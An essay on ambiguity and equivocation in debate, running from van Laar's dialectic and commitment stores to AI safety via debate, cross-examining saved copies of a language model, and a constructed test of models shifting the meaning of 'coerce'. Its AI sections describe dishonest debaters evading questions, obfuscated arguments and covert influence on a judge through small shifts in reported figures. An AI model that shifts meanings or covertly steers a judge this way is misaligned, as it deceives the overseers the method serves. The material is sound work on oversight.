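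6. He must now argue for the warrant or withdraw his thesis. Cases of robbery at gunpoint no longer help him, because his restated argument says nothing about threats.

In one turn, the questioner has found out which claim the debater is defending. She hasn't shown that he is wrong, or even that he equivocated. At move 4 he could also have offered his own reading, such as "poor sellers accept payment because buyers take advantage of their lack of alternatives". That is at least an arguable use of "coerce", so it would survive a test.

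### Claiming that every reading fails

A questioner who raises an ambiguity criticism lists the possible readings without predicting who will win the discussion. She may raise it only because she fears a misunderstanding, and the restated argument may turn out to be excellent. A questioner who raises an equivocation criticism lists the same readings and also claims, in van Laar's words, "I shall win the discussion whatever disambiguated argument you will come up with." This claim matches his third condition for equivocation.

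A debater accused of equivocating challenges the charge by restating his argument and carrying on. The questioner must withdraw the charge immediately if she later accepts his thesis, but it stands if he withdraws the thesis, so nobody can settle the charge when she makes it. A judge who hears "you're equivocating" early in a debate should ask for the restatement immediately but wait until the end before giving the questioner credit for the accusation.

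In the kidney debate, the questioner would be wise to choose the lighter charge. She can easily defeat the reading about threats, and the surgery case gives her a good answer to the reading about alternatives. But she might lose to the reading about taking advantage, and "whatever" also covers readings she has not thought of. She would gain little by running that risk, because the debater has to restate his argument after either charge.

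### How much precision to demand

Van Laar adapted his definition of a disambiguation from the Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess, who used the term *presisering* for restating something more precisely. If R(T) is the set of propositions that a sentence T can express in a given context, then S is less ambiguous than T when R(S) is a proper subset of R(T), meaning that T can express everything S can and something S cannot. The definition compares only two sentences in one context. S may still have several readings, and someone could make it more precise in turn, so the definition sets no stopping point.

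Whether to ask for a more precise statement depends on the case in dispute. "No acceptable alternative" might mean that the seller finds every alternative unacceptable, or that every alternative falls below some standard of decent treatment. A man who will lose his home unless he sells may lack an acceptable alternative in both senses, and separating them would waste a turn. But if the debaters are discussing a man who could pay his debts by taking a dull job he hates, whether he has an acceptable alternative depends on the sense, so the questioner should ask which one the debater means.

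Naess was concerned with two kinds of misunderstanding, pseudo-agreement and pseudo-disagreement, which van Laar illustrates in *Kritiek op dubbelzinnigheid* ("Criticism of ambiguity"), a paper in Dutch. In his example of pseudo-agreement, one speaker says that voting in national elections is a duty, meaning a legal duty, and the other agrees because she is thinking of a social duty. The first speaker then has a concession he hasn't earned. They have a pseudo-disagreement if he means a social duty and she denies it because she is thinking of the law, which withholds a concession he could have used.

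The machine in van Laar's original rules tests only whether a sentence can have the listed readings. A questioner could therefore force a restatement over a real ambiguity that makes no difference to the discussion. In the Dutch paper, the debater may also ask whether the distinction matters. The questioner can answer by showing a pseudo-agreement, which means that she accepts the debater's claim on one reading and doubts it on the other. Or she can make the heavier charge that she will defeat any restated argument.

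In Van Laar's example, a speaker supports a bill to allow ending a life on request because euthanasia is, as a rule, morally acceptable. The questioner distinguishes a wide sense of "euthanasia", ending a life on request, from a narrow one, in which a doctor ends the life of a patient who is suffering unbearably and hopelessly and explicitly asks for it. The questioner grants that euthanasia is acceptable as a rule in the narrow sense but doubts that it is in the wide sense, which is enough to show that the distinction matters. The speaker must now restate her argument, and she may use the word "euthanasia" again only if she makes clear which sense she intends. If the charge of equivocation had failed, the questioner would have had to withdraw it and let the speaker go on using the word without explanation.

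A pedantic objection fails this test. In another of van Laar's examples, Andy says he is good to animals because his cat has never run away. Barry objects that "cat" can mean a female cat or a cat of either sex. Barry may be right about the word, but he can't accept Andy's claim on one reading and doubt it on the other, because the cat's sex has nothing to do with whether Andy treats it well.

Van Laar (2010), in *Ambiguity in argument*, lets each participant correct their own ambiguous wording and criticize the other's. To discourage nitpicking and excessive precision, he also lets both sides examine whether a criticism or correction was appropriate. It makes sense to check corrections too, because a debater who answers a simple question by distinguishing six senses of "coerce" can tire out a questioner as much as one who refuses to distinguish any. In the kidney debate, the questioner could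 ask which of the six senses changes whether the consent is valid, and set the others aside.

Speakers can also be imprecise for honest reasons. Naess recognized that a speaker's intention can be indefinite. For example, someone who says that payment coerces the poor may never have thought about the difference between threats and a lack of alternatives. If he is asked which he meant, the truthful answer is "neither in particular". He can still choose a reading from then on, which is all Ambiguity Dialectic requires.

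Vagueness needs different treatment. "Poor" has borderline cases rather than a few distinct meanings, and it is usually unreasonable to demand the exact income below which a seller counts as poor. The questioner should instead describe a particular seller and ask whether the argument applies to him. The vagueness of "poor" doesn't explain a debater's refusal to classify even a clear case.

### "Unbearable suffering" in the Dutch parliament

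Real political debates rarely follow such tidy rules. Van Laar's doctoral dissertation, *The dialectic of ambiguity* (2003), uses the system to analyse the Dutch parliament's debate on a bill about the termination of life on request and assisted suicide. Three of its four case studies concern the expression "unbearable suffering". The first features the Christian Democrat Clémence Ross-van Dorp, and the second features O.P.G. Vos of the liberal VVD. The third, which also concerns the phrase "beyond psychological treatment", features Vos and Femke Halsema of the GreenLeft party. In the fourth, the justice minister, Benk Korthals, and Agnes Kant of the Socialist Party dispute the phrase "realistic therapy". Records from the lower house list all five as present at a meeting on the bill in 2000 (Tweede Kamer, 2000).

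Kant's public explanation of her vote shows why "unbearable suffering" mattered so much. She wrote that her party, the Socialist Party, did not oppose euthanasia in general but objected to how the conditions were being stretched. By her account, doctors escaped prosecution only if the patient's suffering was unbearable and physical, until a 1994 court ruling in the Chabot case accepted mental suffering as well. "The patient is suffering unbearably" could therefore be read narrowly, to mean only physical suffering, or widely, to include mental suffering.

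Kant's position also passes van Laar's relevance test, because she accepted euthanasia on the narrow reading and resisted it on the wide one. A supporter of the bill who described a patient dying in pain, and then treated Kant's agreement as covering mental suffering, would have relied on pseudo-agreement. Saying openly that mental suffering should count would have put the real moral question to her. Parliament passed the bill over her party's opposition. The Act took effect in 2002 and kept the disputed word, requiring the doctor to be satisfied that the patient's suffering is unbearable, with no prospect of improvement.

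Van Laar also applies the system to a tobacco lawsuit, where three of his five case studies concern the word "cause". According to the abstract of *The dialectic of ambiguity*, the model has proved useful for analysing and evaluating complex debates. That seems fair for analysis after the event. But the politicians and lawyers hadn't agreed to follow these rules, so the cases don't show whether debaters who followed them would expose more equivocations.

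### Using the rules with a language model

A person questioning a language model can use the charge and the restatement with little change. She might write: "Here 'coerces' could mean 'threatens' or 'leaves no acceptable alternative'. Choose one, or propose another, and restate your whole argument without the word." She should list the possible meanings herself, because a model defending a position might omit the one that most weakens its argument. A model can restate a long argument in seconds, a task that is tedious for a human debater. She then has to check that each new premise is a reading of the old one and that the conclusion hasn't become weaker.

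The ban on S should extend to the word at issue and its close synonyms, as in Chalmers's method of elimination. Van Laar's original rules bar only a sentence, so a debater could obey them and still write that poverty "compels" people to sell. The reset is harder to enforce, because the old argument stays in the conversation and the model may return to it. The questioner can quote the restated argument at the start of each later question. She should also keep the original, since a judge needs both versions to see whether the debater has returned to a claim it gave up.

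A model's agreement that it used a word ambiguously is weak evidence that it did. Van Laar proposes that a debater has committed the fallacy of ambiguity if and only if the questioner can convince him, in a side discussion with its own rules, that his expression was ambiguous in a way that mattered. Blair (2003), in *Commentary on van Laar*, compares this to saying that someone lied if and only if you convince him that he lied. He objects that two people can agree and both be wrong, and that an onlooker may judge an argument better than the people having it. This objection is especially serious for language models, which often give way when a user insists. One precaution is to raise a second charge that is plainly mistaken, for example that "kidney" is ambiguous in the same argument. If the model accepts that charge too, its acceptance of the first is very little evidence of ambiguity. In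 a judged debate, the judge should decide whether the charge succeeds.

The judge then needs a replacement for the utterance meaning machine. Van Laar remarks that the human brain resembles such a machine, except that the machine's results are public and binding. His dissertation abstract describes adding a specific testing machine as a major step towards a computer program for the whole system. Blair asks what would count as linguistic evidence that a reading is inadmissible, and van Laar's papers don't really answer him. For moral words, published usage is a good first source of evidence. Both readings of "coerce" appear in philosophers' debates, so the questioner didn't invent either.

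A replacement for the machine only has to reject duplicates and readings that no competent speaker could intend. It doesn't have to determine what "coerce" really means, because an unsettled case counts as positive and only a negative result changes anything. Moral words will often produce unsettled cases, as "drive" did with the man who pushed his car with the engine running.

A human judge with a good dictionary could usually do that. A second language model probably could too, if it saw the sentence and its context but didn't know which side the answer would benefit. Both may miss readings that are natural to other people. Macagno and Bigi, who study misunderstandings in medical conversations, trace conflicting interpretations to presumptions that differ between cultures. A judge should therefore consult more than one reader, preferably from different backgrounds, and reject a listed reading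 only if none of them can see how the sentence could mean that.

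## Cross-examining a debater before it knows how its answer will be used

Van Laar's rules require a debater to restate his whole argument once he has chosen a reading, but debaters in an ordinary debate haven't agreed to do this. When a questioner asks "What do you mean by 'coerce'?", the debater explains only that word, and by then he usually knows which premise she doubts. If she has just doubted premise 1 of the kidney argument, that payment coerces poor sellers, he can say that he meant a lack of acceptable alternatives. If she has doubted premise 2, that coerced consent is invalid, he can say that he meant threats. Either answer is a fair reply, and she learns only which sense suits him at that moment. In cross-examination, she asks him what he means before he knows how she will use his answer.

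### The physics debates at OpenAI

The idea comes from a team at OpenAI that spent the second half of 2019 testing debate with people in place of AI systems. One debater honestly defended the correct answer to a physics question, another defended a worse answer, and a judge who knew less physics had to choose between them (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020, *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*). The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. They set the target that high because they wanted honesty to have a clear, systematic advantage rather than a slight statistical edge.

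The early free-text debates did not work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on each and could question the debaters. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them, or complained that they were too vague to answer. In one exchange, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice in the water had frozen with uneven density. The other debater asked what "the density varying" meant and added another question, which gained him time and changed the subject. Judges also found it hard to remember which objections a debater had answered.

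The team then tried stricter formats, in which the debaters picked one disputed claim and spent the next round only on it. These formats exposed a problem with ambiguity, because a debater who had to defend one small claim could still decide what the claim meant. This work is the source of the scheme used earlier for the kidney argument, in which an ambiguous claim X has readings X1 and X2.

In one of the team's examples, an iceberg with a large air bubble inside floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, so its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases and water spills over the edge. "The iceberg" can mean the ice alone, or the ice together with the air inside it. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but that doesn't make the tub overflow, because the ice only takes up room that the air took up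 before. An increase in the combined displacement of ice and air would make water spill, but that displacement stays the same. Whichever step the honest debater attacked, her opponent could choose the meaning that made that step true.

She could try to explain the switch to the judge, but she had very little space, and Barnes and colleagues report that such explanations did not work reliably. She could also ask for the meaning before attacking anything. That is enough when a word has two senses and the debate has room to separate them, but it fails when the explanation is itself ambiguous and the judge loses patience before all the ambiguities are resolved. The judge can't simply penalize ambiguous statements either, since honest debaters make them too.

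### Questioning an earlier copy

The team's remedy was to put the question to a copy of the debater as he was when he made the statement:

1. Save a copy of the debater immediately after he states the argument.
2. Ask the copy what the suspect word means. It has seen nothing that happened later, so it cannot know which premise the questioner will attack.
3. Put the same question to further fresh copies, which cannot communicate with one another.
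4. If they agree, attack whichever premise their answer makes false. If they disagree, show the judge the contradictory answers.

The cross-examination happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the exchanges that the questioner quotes. The rules limited each question and each answer to 200 characters.

In the simplest example, a debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, although there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). He counts three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10", but the second count is right only if the range includes 5, which he has already counted. His opponent asks an earlier copy of the debater what "between 5 and 10" means, and the copy answers that it means more than 5 and at most 10. She can now attack the claim that this range contains two primes, because 7 is the only prime in it. If the copy had included 5, she would have attacked the addition, because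 it counts 5 twice.

For the iceberg, the question is whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to ice alone or to ice and air. There are three cases:

- The copies usually say "ice alone". The honest debater accepts that this displacement increases and attacks the step from there to the spilling water.
- The copies usually say "ice and air". She attacks the claim that the displacement increases, because the air escapes and does not sink.
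- The copies refuse to answer or reject both options. She rewords the question to meet their complaint, and if they still refuse, she shows the judge the refusal.

In the kidney debate, she could ask a copy whether "coerces" in his argument requires a threat. If it does, she attacks premise 1. If a lack of acceptable alternatives is enough, she attacks premise 2 with the case of life-saving surgery. If the copy says coercion is too complicated for a yes or no, she should ask what else it involves, because he may have meant that the buyer takes advantage of the seller.

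A debater could try to escape cross-examination by never committing to anything. Barnes and colleagues answer that it needs specific claims to build a case. If a copy of the debater is asked whether some claim C is true and replies that the question is badly framed, the opponent can quote that reply, so the debater should not be able to use C later to support its case. This seems fair to an honest debater too, since it may have excellent reasons for not endorsing C and loses only the use of that claim. Barnes and colleagues still thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat the method.

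One of their rules seems to give the questioner too much freedom. She may ask her question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. Ten tries are enough to find a debater's usual answer, since an answer he gives more than half the time will be missing from fewer than one in a thousand sets of ten. But an answer he gives only 10% of the time will appear at least once in about 65% of sets, so a debater whose meaning is quite steady can look inconsistent if the judge sees two selected answers. The judge should see how many times the questioner asked and how often each answer came up.

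People can't be copied, so the team devised two substitutes for use with human debaters. In one, a debater who gets an unexpected answer about an earlier statement may return the debate to that point. Her opponent confirms what he meant, and they replay the debate from there. This relies on good faith, because a losing debater could keep going back. In the other, each debater has a partner outside the room. When a debater seems to have adjusted his answer, his partner reads the debate only up to the original statement and answers the same question. The challenger's partner then sees both answers and guesses which came from the person who had not read the rest. A correct guess wins the debate for the challenger. The team had not tested this version. Its obvious weakness is that a blind guess is right half the time, so a debater with less than an even chance of winning should make the challenge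 whether or not she suspects anything.

### What theorists have proved and what experimenters have measured

The strongest result in favour of cross-examination is mathematical. In the standard model of debate, the judge is a fast but limited algorithm and the debaters can compute anything. Irving and colleagues showed that such a judge can reach correct answers to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Cross-examination extends this to NEXP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions a computer could check in exponential time, even if the solutions are exponentially long. Theorists generally believe that NEXP is much larger than PSPACE.

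Cross-examining separate copies of a debater helps by removing ambiguity. Suppose a dishonest debater makes a false claim about the result of an enormous computation and describes its halfway state, which is too large to write out. His opponent wants to know whether the error lies before or after that point. At first, she can find out by asking about a single well-chosen digit of the halfway state. But as the debate narrows to smaller stretches, the state at each end becomes vague as well. He can then wait to see which half she attacks and settle on a halfway state that makes that half correct. She can prevent this by asking each copy for a different digit, because their answers will sooner or later conflict unless they all answer from one fully specified state.

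The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano explain in *Debate update* that if the debaters' power is limited, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions in a much smaller class called MA, for which a fast judge can check a proof short enough to write down. The problem is obfuscated arguments, their term for long arguments with a flaw that neither debater can find. Their toy example uses a huge number that everyone knows is not prime, although nobody knows its factors. The dishonest debater says that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X, so it has no prime factors at all. At least one premise is false, but the honest debater can't say which.

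They believed that a dishonest debater could build arguments of this kind for every physics question they were studying. Cross-examination doesn't help, because the debater can be clear about each step. The kidney argument has only two premises, so ambiguity is the greater danger there. But a case built on forecasts of how a market would affect prices, waiting lists and unpaid donors might contain dozens of steps, and the questioner could know exactly what each one meant without knowing which was wrong.

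Later theorists have tried to solve this problem, for instance in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) relies on a new protocol intended to avoid obfuscated arguments. The protocol is useful only when small changes in the probabilities fed into a computation don't change the result much. Otherwise, it returns no answer.

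Theorists also use "cross-examination" for something else, so readers should check what it means in each paper. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), one debater performs a computation and the other verifies a single step. This finds an error in a record whose meaning is already clear.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study a related design. A debater reports a probability at each step of a computation, and an opponent can stop the debate and have the judge check the latest figure. Because the check allows a small margin of error, the debater can shift every figure slightly and still win. Each shift conveys little, but over many rounds the debater can use them to give the judge a good deal of information about some other matter it wants to influence. Holland and colleagues propose a further check for small discrepancies that persist over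 several rounds. Their result is theoretical, but it identifies a kind of influence that questions about meaning would miss. For example, a debater could use "coerce" in one sense throughout and still sway the judge by describing only the most desperate sellers.

No published experiment seems to measure how often questioning earlier copies of a debater exposes a change of meaning, in ethics or in any other subject. Barnes and colleagues wrote that cross-examination seemed promising in several practical examples, but they gave no accuracy rate for debates with or without it. In more recent experiments, debaters mostly make speeches or answer questions after seeing the debate so far. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, the human judge could question either debater in each of three rounds, but the debater had seen everything said up to that point. *Debate Helps Weak Judges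 Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses speeches by a proposer and a critic, and *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) uses six speeches in a fixed order. The instructions for AI debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) allowed them to ignore objections and revise their claims, though opponents could keep raising whatever went unanswered.

### Branching a conversation with a language model

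Language models remove the practical obstacle that the OpenAI team faced with people. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) points out that a questioner can run several copies of a model, or query the same model after deleting earlier debate messages from its context (the text it reads before answering). Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly describes cross-examination as erasing the opponent's memory of the current debate and asking it to commit to whether a proposition is true.

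A user can do this by saving the conversation just after the model has stated its argument. Each time she resends the saved text with a new question, she starts a branch that contains nothing from the others. The branches stay separate only if she turns off any feature that carries memories between conversations. To pin down what the model means by a word, she asks about it in one branch and uses the answer in the main debate.

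Branches also allow a test that the OpenAI rules did not include. A user can challenge premise 1 in some branches and premise 2 in others, then ask every copy the same question and see whether the answer depends on the challenge. Suppose she saves a conversation in which a model has given the argument against paying for kidneys. She sends 20 copies a challenge to premise 1 ("Why should anyone believe that payment coerces poor sellers?") and 20 a challenge to premise 2 ("Why should anyone believe that coerced consent is invalid?"). After each copy replies, she asks whether "coerce" in the original argument requires a threat. She then repeats the test with a different model.

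| Copies answering "a threat is required" | After a challenge to premise 1 | After a challenge to premise 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Model B | 10 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

When premise 1 is under attack, the convenient answer is that no threat is required; when premise 2 is under attack, it is that a threat is required. Model A gave the convenient answer 16 times out of 20 in each group, so it said a threat was required 4 times in the first group and 16 times in the second. If the challenge had made no difference to its answers, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about four times in 10,000.

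Model B gave the convenient answer 21 times out of 40, about what chance would produce. Its copies disagreed as much as Model A's did, with roughly half of each model's 40 copies answering that coercion requires a threat. But Model B's disagreement was unrelated to which premise needed defending. Model B may have no settled meaning for "coerce", or the question may confuse it. Its argument still needs to be restated with a single sense of the word, but the user has no evidence that the model adjusts the meaning to suit the challenge.

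If Model A's figures were reversed, to 16 and 4, the meaning would still depend on the challenge but would shift against the model's interest. A model that gives way too easily might produce that result by adopting whichever sense helps the person objecting. Less extreme figures, such as 7 and 13, call for caution because chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine.

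The wording of the challenges can spoil the test. If the user objects to premise 1 by saying that nobody threatened the sellers, she has suggested one of the answers. Both challenges should therefore leave out "threat" and "alternative", and they should be similar in length and tone. Her final question should be about how the model used "coercion" in its argument, because asking for the best definition invites a new answer. She should also vary the order in which she offers the options. If she has set the model to give nearly the same reply every time, she will learn little more from 20 copies than from one.

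A model's answers can also shift for reasons unrelated to any challenge. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) likens its test to cross-examination in court and proposes that a model which really affirms an answer should give it again in logically equivalent contexts. Newer models tend to score higher on this kind of consistency on a benchmark of high-school statistics, but moral answers may well be less steady. As a baseline, the user could ask a third group of 20 copies for a short summary of the argument instead of challenging them, then ask the same question about "coerce".

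Even a clear result like Model A's shows only that the meaning varies between branches. Within a single branch, the model might choose one sense in response to the objection and keep to it, which would be an acceptable clarification. To find out, the user can continue a branch where the copy defended premise 1 by saying that no threat is required, and ask it to defend premise 2 in the same sense. If it offers cases of robbery at gunpoint, she has found an equivocation within one conversation and no longer needs the statistics.

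A user alone with a model also has to do the opposing debater's work. Researchers call this arrangement consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that experiments have found judges less accurate in consultancy than in debate when the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. With human consultants, many errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. A user may learn from branching what "coerce" means in the model's argument, but she still has to think of the surgery case herself. She could ask a second model for objections, but she would need to check them.

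### When neither debater is wholly right

The OpenAI judges were told to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest and never misled them. This made their task much easier, because any debater they caught misleading them should lose, and they could accept anything both debaters agreed on. Barnes and colleagues acknowledged that the assumption might be false. They argued that if judges who follow the instruction prefer an honest debater to any dishonest opponent, then honesty is the best strategy for both sides, and it hardly matters how the judge decides between two dishonest debaters.

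That defence is harder to apply to ethics. In the physics experiments, the honest debater also had the right answer, and the team looked for questions with one clearly right answer for anyone who understood them. Even so, while constructing dishonest arguments, they realized that several promising questions were underspecified and that there was a reasonable case for the other answer. People who write debates about moral questions should expect this to happen often.

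In the kidney debate, both sides have an argument that depends on an ambiguous word, so a judge who rejects the first debater caught shifting may favour whoever asked questions first. The judge can't safely rely on agreement between the debaters either. Both might accept that a sale is permissible whenever the seller's consent is valid, and both might be wrong, because a market could harm people outside the sale. Barnes and colleagues raise a related worry about training AI systems. If the judge rewards only complete honesty, a system may get no reward for becoming somewhat less dishonest. When both sides of a moral debate are partly at fault, the judge has to compare their faults.

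The method of fixing a word's meaning doesn't need the assumption. An argument that works only if "coerce" changes meaning partway through is bad whatever the truth about kidney sales, and a judge can discover this without knowing that truth. The judge should therefore discount the argument, let the debater offer another for the same conclusion, and question copies of both debaters in the same way.

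The questioner also gains less from the answer in ethics. In the physics argument, once a debater has said what "the iceberg" means, one step is false and his opponent can demonstrate it. But if a debater says that coercion requires no threat, the judge still has to weigh a contested moral claim. Barnes and Christiano later had the judge decide which of two answers is better, because it is often unclear whether a claim counts as true. This helps in ethics because a judge can compare answers without a theory of moral truth, although the comparison will still reflect the judge's own moral views.

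They also added a question-definer, a person who tells the debaters what the original question means and does not see the debate. For kidney sales, the question-definer could usefully say whether the buyer is a private patient or a public agency, and whether the seller may withdraw before the operation. But if the question-definer said that consent is valid whenever nobody makes a threat, that would settle the main point in dispute. Each debater should have to explain what they mean by "valid consent" while the other cross-examines them.

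## Recording commitments across turns

Cross-examination establishes what a debater means at one point in a debate. If he uses the same word differently ten turns later, or drops a claim and then argues from it again, the questioner has to remember his earlier statement in order to object. The judge can check her objection only if somebody recorded that statement. A commitment store is the standard tool for keeping this record.

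### Hamblin's commitment store

Hamblin proposed the commitment store in his book *Fallacies*. A commitment is a proposition that a speaker has gone on record as accepting. Walton and Johnson (2011) explain in *Editors' Introduction* that two speakers take turns making moves, such as asserting a claim or giving an argument, and each move adds propositions to a speaker's store or removes them. Walton and Johnson contrast this with models of reasoning that start from a person's beliefs and desires, which are private. This difference is useful when the debater is a language model, because a questioner can hold the model to what it wrote without deciding what it believes, or whether it believes anything.

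A speaker can also take on a commitment by answering a question. Walton (1993), in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, points out that someone who answers yes without qualification accepts whatever the question presupposes. A debater who says yes to "Should the law stop buyers coercing the poor?" has accepted that buyers coerce the poor, which makes the question a trap unless he had already said so.

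In one of Hamblin's systems, a speaker withdraws a statement by saying "No commitment". If he is committed to both a statement and its denial, the other speaker can say "Resolve", and the first speaker must then withdraw one of them. *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion* (Krabbe, 1999) illustrates this with a man who says he never answers questions. He agrees that saying so was an answer, and when reminded of his claim he retreats to "Well, sometimes."

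The weakness of these rules is that players can withdraw commitments without penalty. Krabbe notes that both speakers can go on retracting forever. A player could also reply "No commitment" to every question, as Walton notes, and nobody could then refute them.

### What a retraction costs

Walton and Krabbe tried to solve this problem in their book *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), which Krabbe's paper summarizes and extends. They could not ban retraction, because every successful discussion ends with one, when either the speaker gives up his thesis or his opponent gives up her doubt. But retractions can wreck a discussion. In one of Krabbe's examples, a speaker agrees that a man is trustworthy, hears that they must therefore accept the man's statement, and then says that perhaps the man isn't really trustworthy.

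Their rules depend on whether the speaker asserted the claim or only conceded it. He has to defend an assertion if somebody challenges it, while a concession only lets the other side use the claim in an argument. If the kidney debater concedes that most buyers are desperate patients, the questioner may build on that but may not demand that he prove it. Krabbe calls that demand a subtle kind of straw man. Every assertion is also a concession, so a debater who argues from "coerced consent is invalid" must let the questioner argue from it too. If he challenges it when she does, he can no longer use it himself.

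A speaker may retract an assertion without explaining why, since he is giving in to his opponent. If the assertion was his thesis, he loses that part of the debate. If it was a reason, he also loses any reasons he gave to support it and any that worked only in combination with it. Krabbe's example is Peter, who argues that the fine skating weather will hold because John says that the almanac says so. Once Peter gives up his appeal to the almanac, John's reliability no longer matters. After a comment by Chris Reed, Krabbe limited the rule to reasons that depend on each other, so a separate argument for the same conclusion survives.

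Peter keeps his thesis and turns to weather reports. By contrast, Prakken (2017), in *Argument*, gives a short dialogue in which Paul retracts a premise that Olga has attacked, then retracts his conclusion because he has no other way to defend it. A debater who loses the argument for a conclusion therefore has to find another argument or withdraw the conclusion.

Krabbe sorts concessions by how hard they are to take back. In a relaxed discussion, a speaker can withdraw a *free* concession without explanation. He must justify withdrawing a *presumption*, which both sides take for granted until there is evidence against it. He cannot withdraw an *axiom*, which both sides have agreed to accept throughout. If the kidney debaters agree at the start that every seller is an adult who knows the medical risks, a debater who later denies this has started a different debate.

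Another rule makes even free concessions hard to withdraw. A speaker who has conceded all the premises of an argument must concede its conclusion or give up a premise. He can choose which premise to give up, but his own case may depend on the one he would most like to drop.

### Commitments that a speaker never stated

Walton and Krabbe divide each commitment store into a *light side*, of commitments the speaker has openly accepted, and a *dark side*, of commitments that others can only infer from what the speaker says and does. Walton's example is the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that supported a much larger national health-care system. Critics objected that conservatives should oppose government services that private firms could provide. They inferred this commitment from the conservative position in general, regardless of what the Foundation had said. Defenders of the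 plan replied that there could be a "progressive conservatism" with room for compassion.

Walton's test for such a commitment is to ask, "Are you committed to this or not?" Suppose the debater who opposes kidney sales has defended high pay for dangerous work on fishing boats, even when poor people take the jobs. The questioner may suspect that he accepts the general principle that paying people to take a risk doesn't invalidate their consent. She should ask him before she uses it. He may think that selling an organ is different from risking an injury, in which case she has learned something about his view but hasn't found an inconsistency.

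Some of Walton's formal games are harsher. If a player denies a commitment on his dark side, the rules immediately move it to the light side, where his opponent can use it. This works in a game because the rules specify what the dark side contains, but in a real debate the questioner can only guess. Krabbe suggests that, once a hidden commitment comes to light, the speaker might not be allowed to retract it for the rest of the dialogue. That seems too strict for ethics. People often discover that they have been relying on a moral principle only when someone shows them what it implies, and they may then have good reason to give it up.

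### Keeping the record

A questioner, or an assistant working for the judge, can turn these ideas into a procedure:

1. Break each turn into separate claims and copy the debater's exact words.
2. Paraphrase each claim so that it makes sense on its own, and ask the debater to confirm or correct the paraphrase.
3. Record the turn, the exact words, the sense of each key term, the force of the claim (asserted, conceded or supposed), its status, and what depends on it.
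4. Compare each new claim with the earlier ones, both singly and in combination.
5. If some of them conflict, quote them and ask the debater to retract one or explain how they fit together.
6. After a retraction, find everything that depended on the retracted claim, then everything that depended on that, until you reach the conclusion.

If the debater hasn't specified a sense, the entry should list the possible senses and mark the choice as open. Van Laar holds that someone who asserts an ambiguous sentence is committed to at least one of its readings, so the questioner can't just record whichever reading is easiest to attack.

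She should also mark retracted claims instead of deleting them. Hamblin's store keeps only current commitments, and van Laar's rules replace its contents after a restatement. But a debater who makes a motte-and-bailey shift returns to a claim he had abandoned, and she needs the old entry to notice this.

The table quotes what the debater opposing payment says in six turns of a constructed debate. It omits the paraphrases to save space.

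| Claim | Turn | Exact words | Sense of "coerce" | Force | What depends on it | Status after turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | "The consent of poor sellers is invalid." | Not used | Asserted | Nothing yet | Stands, but without support since turn 5 |
| B | 2 | "Payment for a kidney coerces poor sellers." | Leave no acceptable alternative | Asserted | A, together with C | Out of use since turn 5 |
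| C | 2 | "Coerced consent is invalid." | Leave no acceptable alternative | Asserted | A, together with B | Retracted at turn 5 |
| D | 3 | "Buyers do not coerce anyone." | Threaten | Conceded | Nothing | Stands |
| E | 4 | "A woman with a burst appendix has no acceptable alternative to surgery." | Not used | Conceded | Nothing | Stands |
| F | 4 | "Her consent to the surgery is valid." | Not used | Conceded | Nothing | Stands |
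| None | 5 | "I withdraw the claim that coerced consent is invalid." | Leave no acceptable alternative | Retraction of C | | |
| G | 6 | "Suppose buyers take advantage of poor sellers." | Not used | Supposed | A, together with H, if he asserts G | Supposed only |
| H | 6 | "Then the sellers' consent is invalid." | Not used | Asserted on condition that G is true | A, together with G, if he asserts G | Stands as a conditional |

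At turn 3, the debater says that buyers do not coerce anyone (D). This and his earlier claim that payment coerces poor sellers (B) can both be true, although they seem contradictory. When he confirmed the paraphrases, he explained that B means poor sellers accept payment because they have no acceptable alternative, and that D means no buyer threatens them. If a questioner announced a contradiction, the debater could win some credit with the judge by showing that the questioner was wrong.

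The sense column can also reveal a fault where there is no contradiction. Suppose he had confirmed B with "coerce" in the sense "leave no acceptable alternative" and C with "coerce" in the sense "threaten". The two claims would be consistent, so someone checking only for contradictions would pass them, but they would no longer support A because the argument would equivocate on "coerce".

The real conflict comes at turn 4, when the questioner asks about the woman with the burst appendix. The respondent concedes that she has no acceptable alternative (E) and that her consent is valid (F). But E and C, in the sense he confirmed, together imply that her consent is invalid. Any two of the three claims are consistent, so comparing claims in pairs would miss the conflict. The questioner quotes all three, and the respondent gives up C at turn 5. He could have given up F instead, but he would have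 had to say that the surgeon operated without valid consent.

The questioner now works out what the retraction changes. C supported A only in combination with B, so without C, B no longer supports A, and A has no argument behind it. Nobody has shown that B is false, and the debater may still think it is true. At turn 6 he suggests a new argument, but he only supposes that buyers take advantage of poor sellers. A remains unsupported until he asserts this, and then he will have to defend it. If he says at turn 7 that the sellers' consent is invalid because payment coerces them, the questioner can point to turn 5, but this doesn't settle whether he is being evasive or has forgotten.

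### Where the record can mislead

A careless paraphrase can create a contradiction. If the debater says that payment puts pressure on poor sellers and the questioner writes down that it coerces them, she may later accuse him of denying something he never said. Asking him to confirm the paraphrase helps, but it also lets him weaken the claim. He might "correct" the paraphrase of B to "payment raises concerns about coercion", which hedges his original words instead of restating them. She should record the correction as a new claim and ask whether he retracts the old one.

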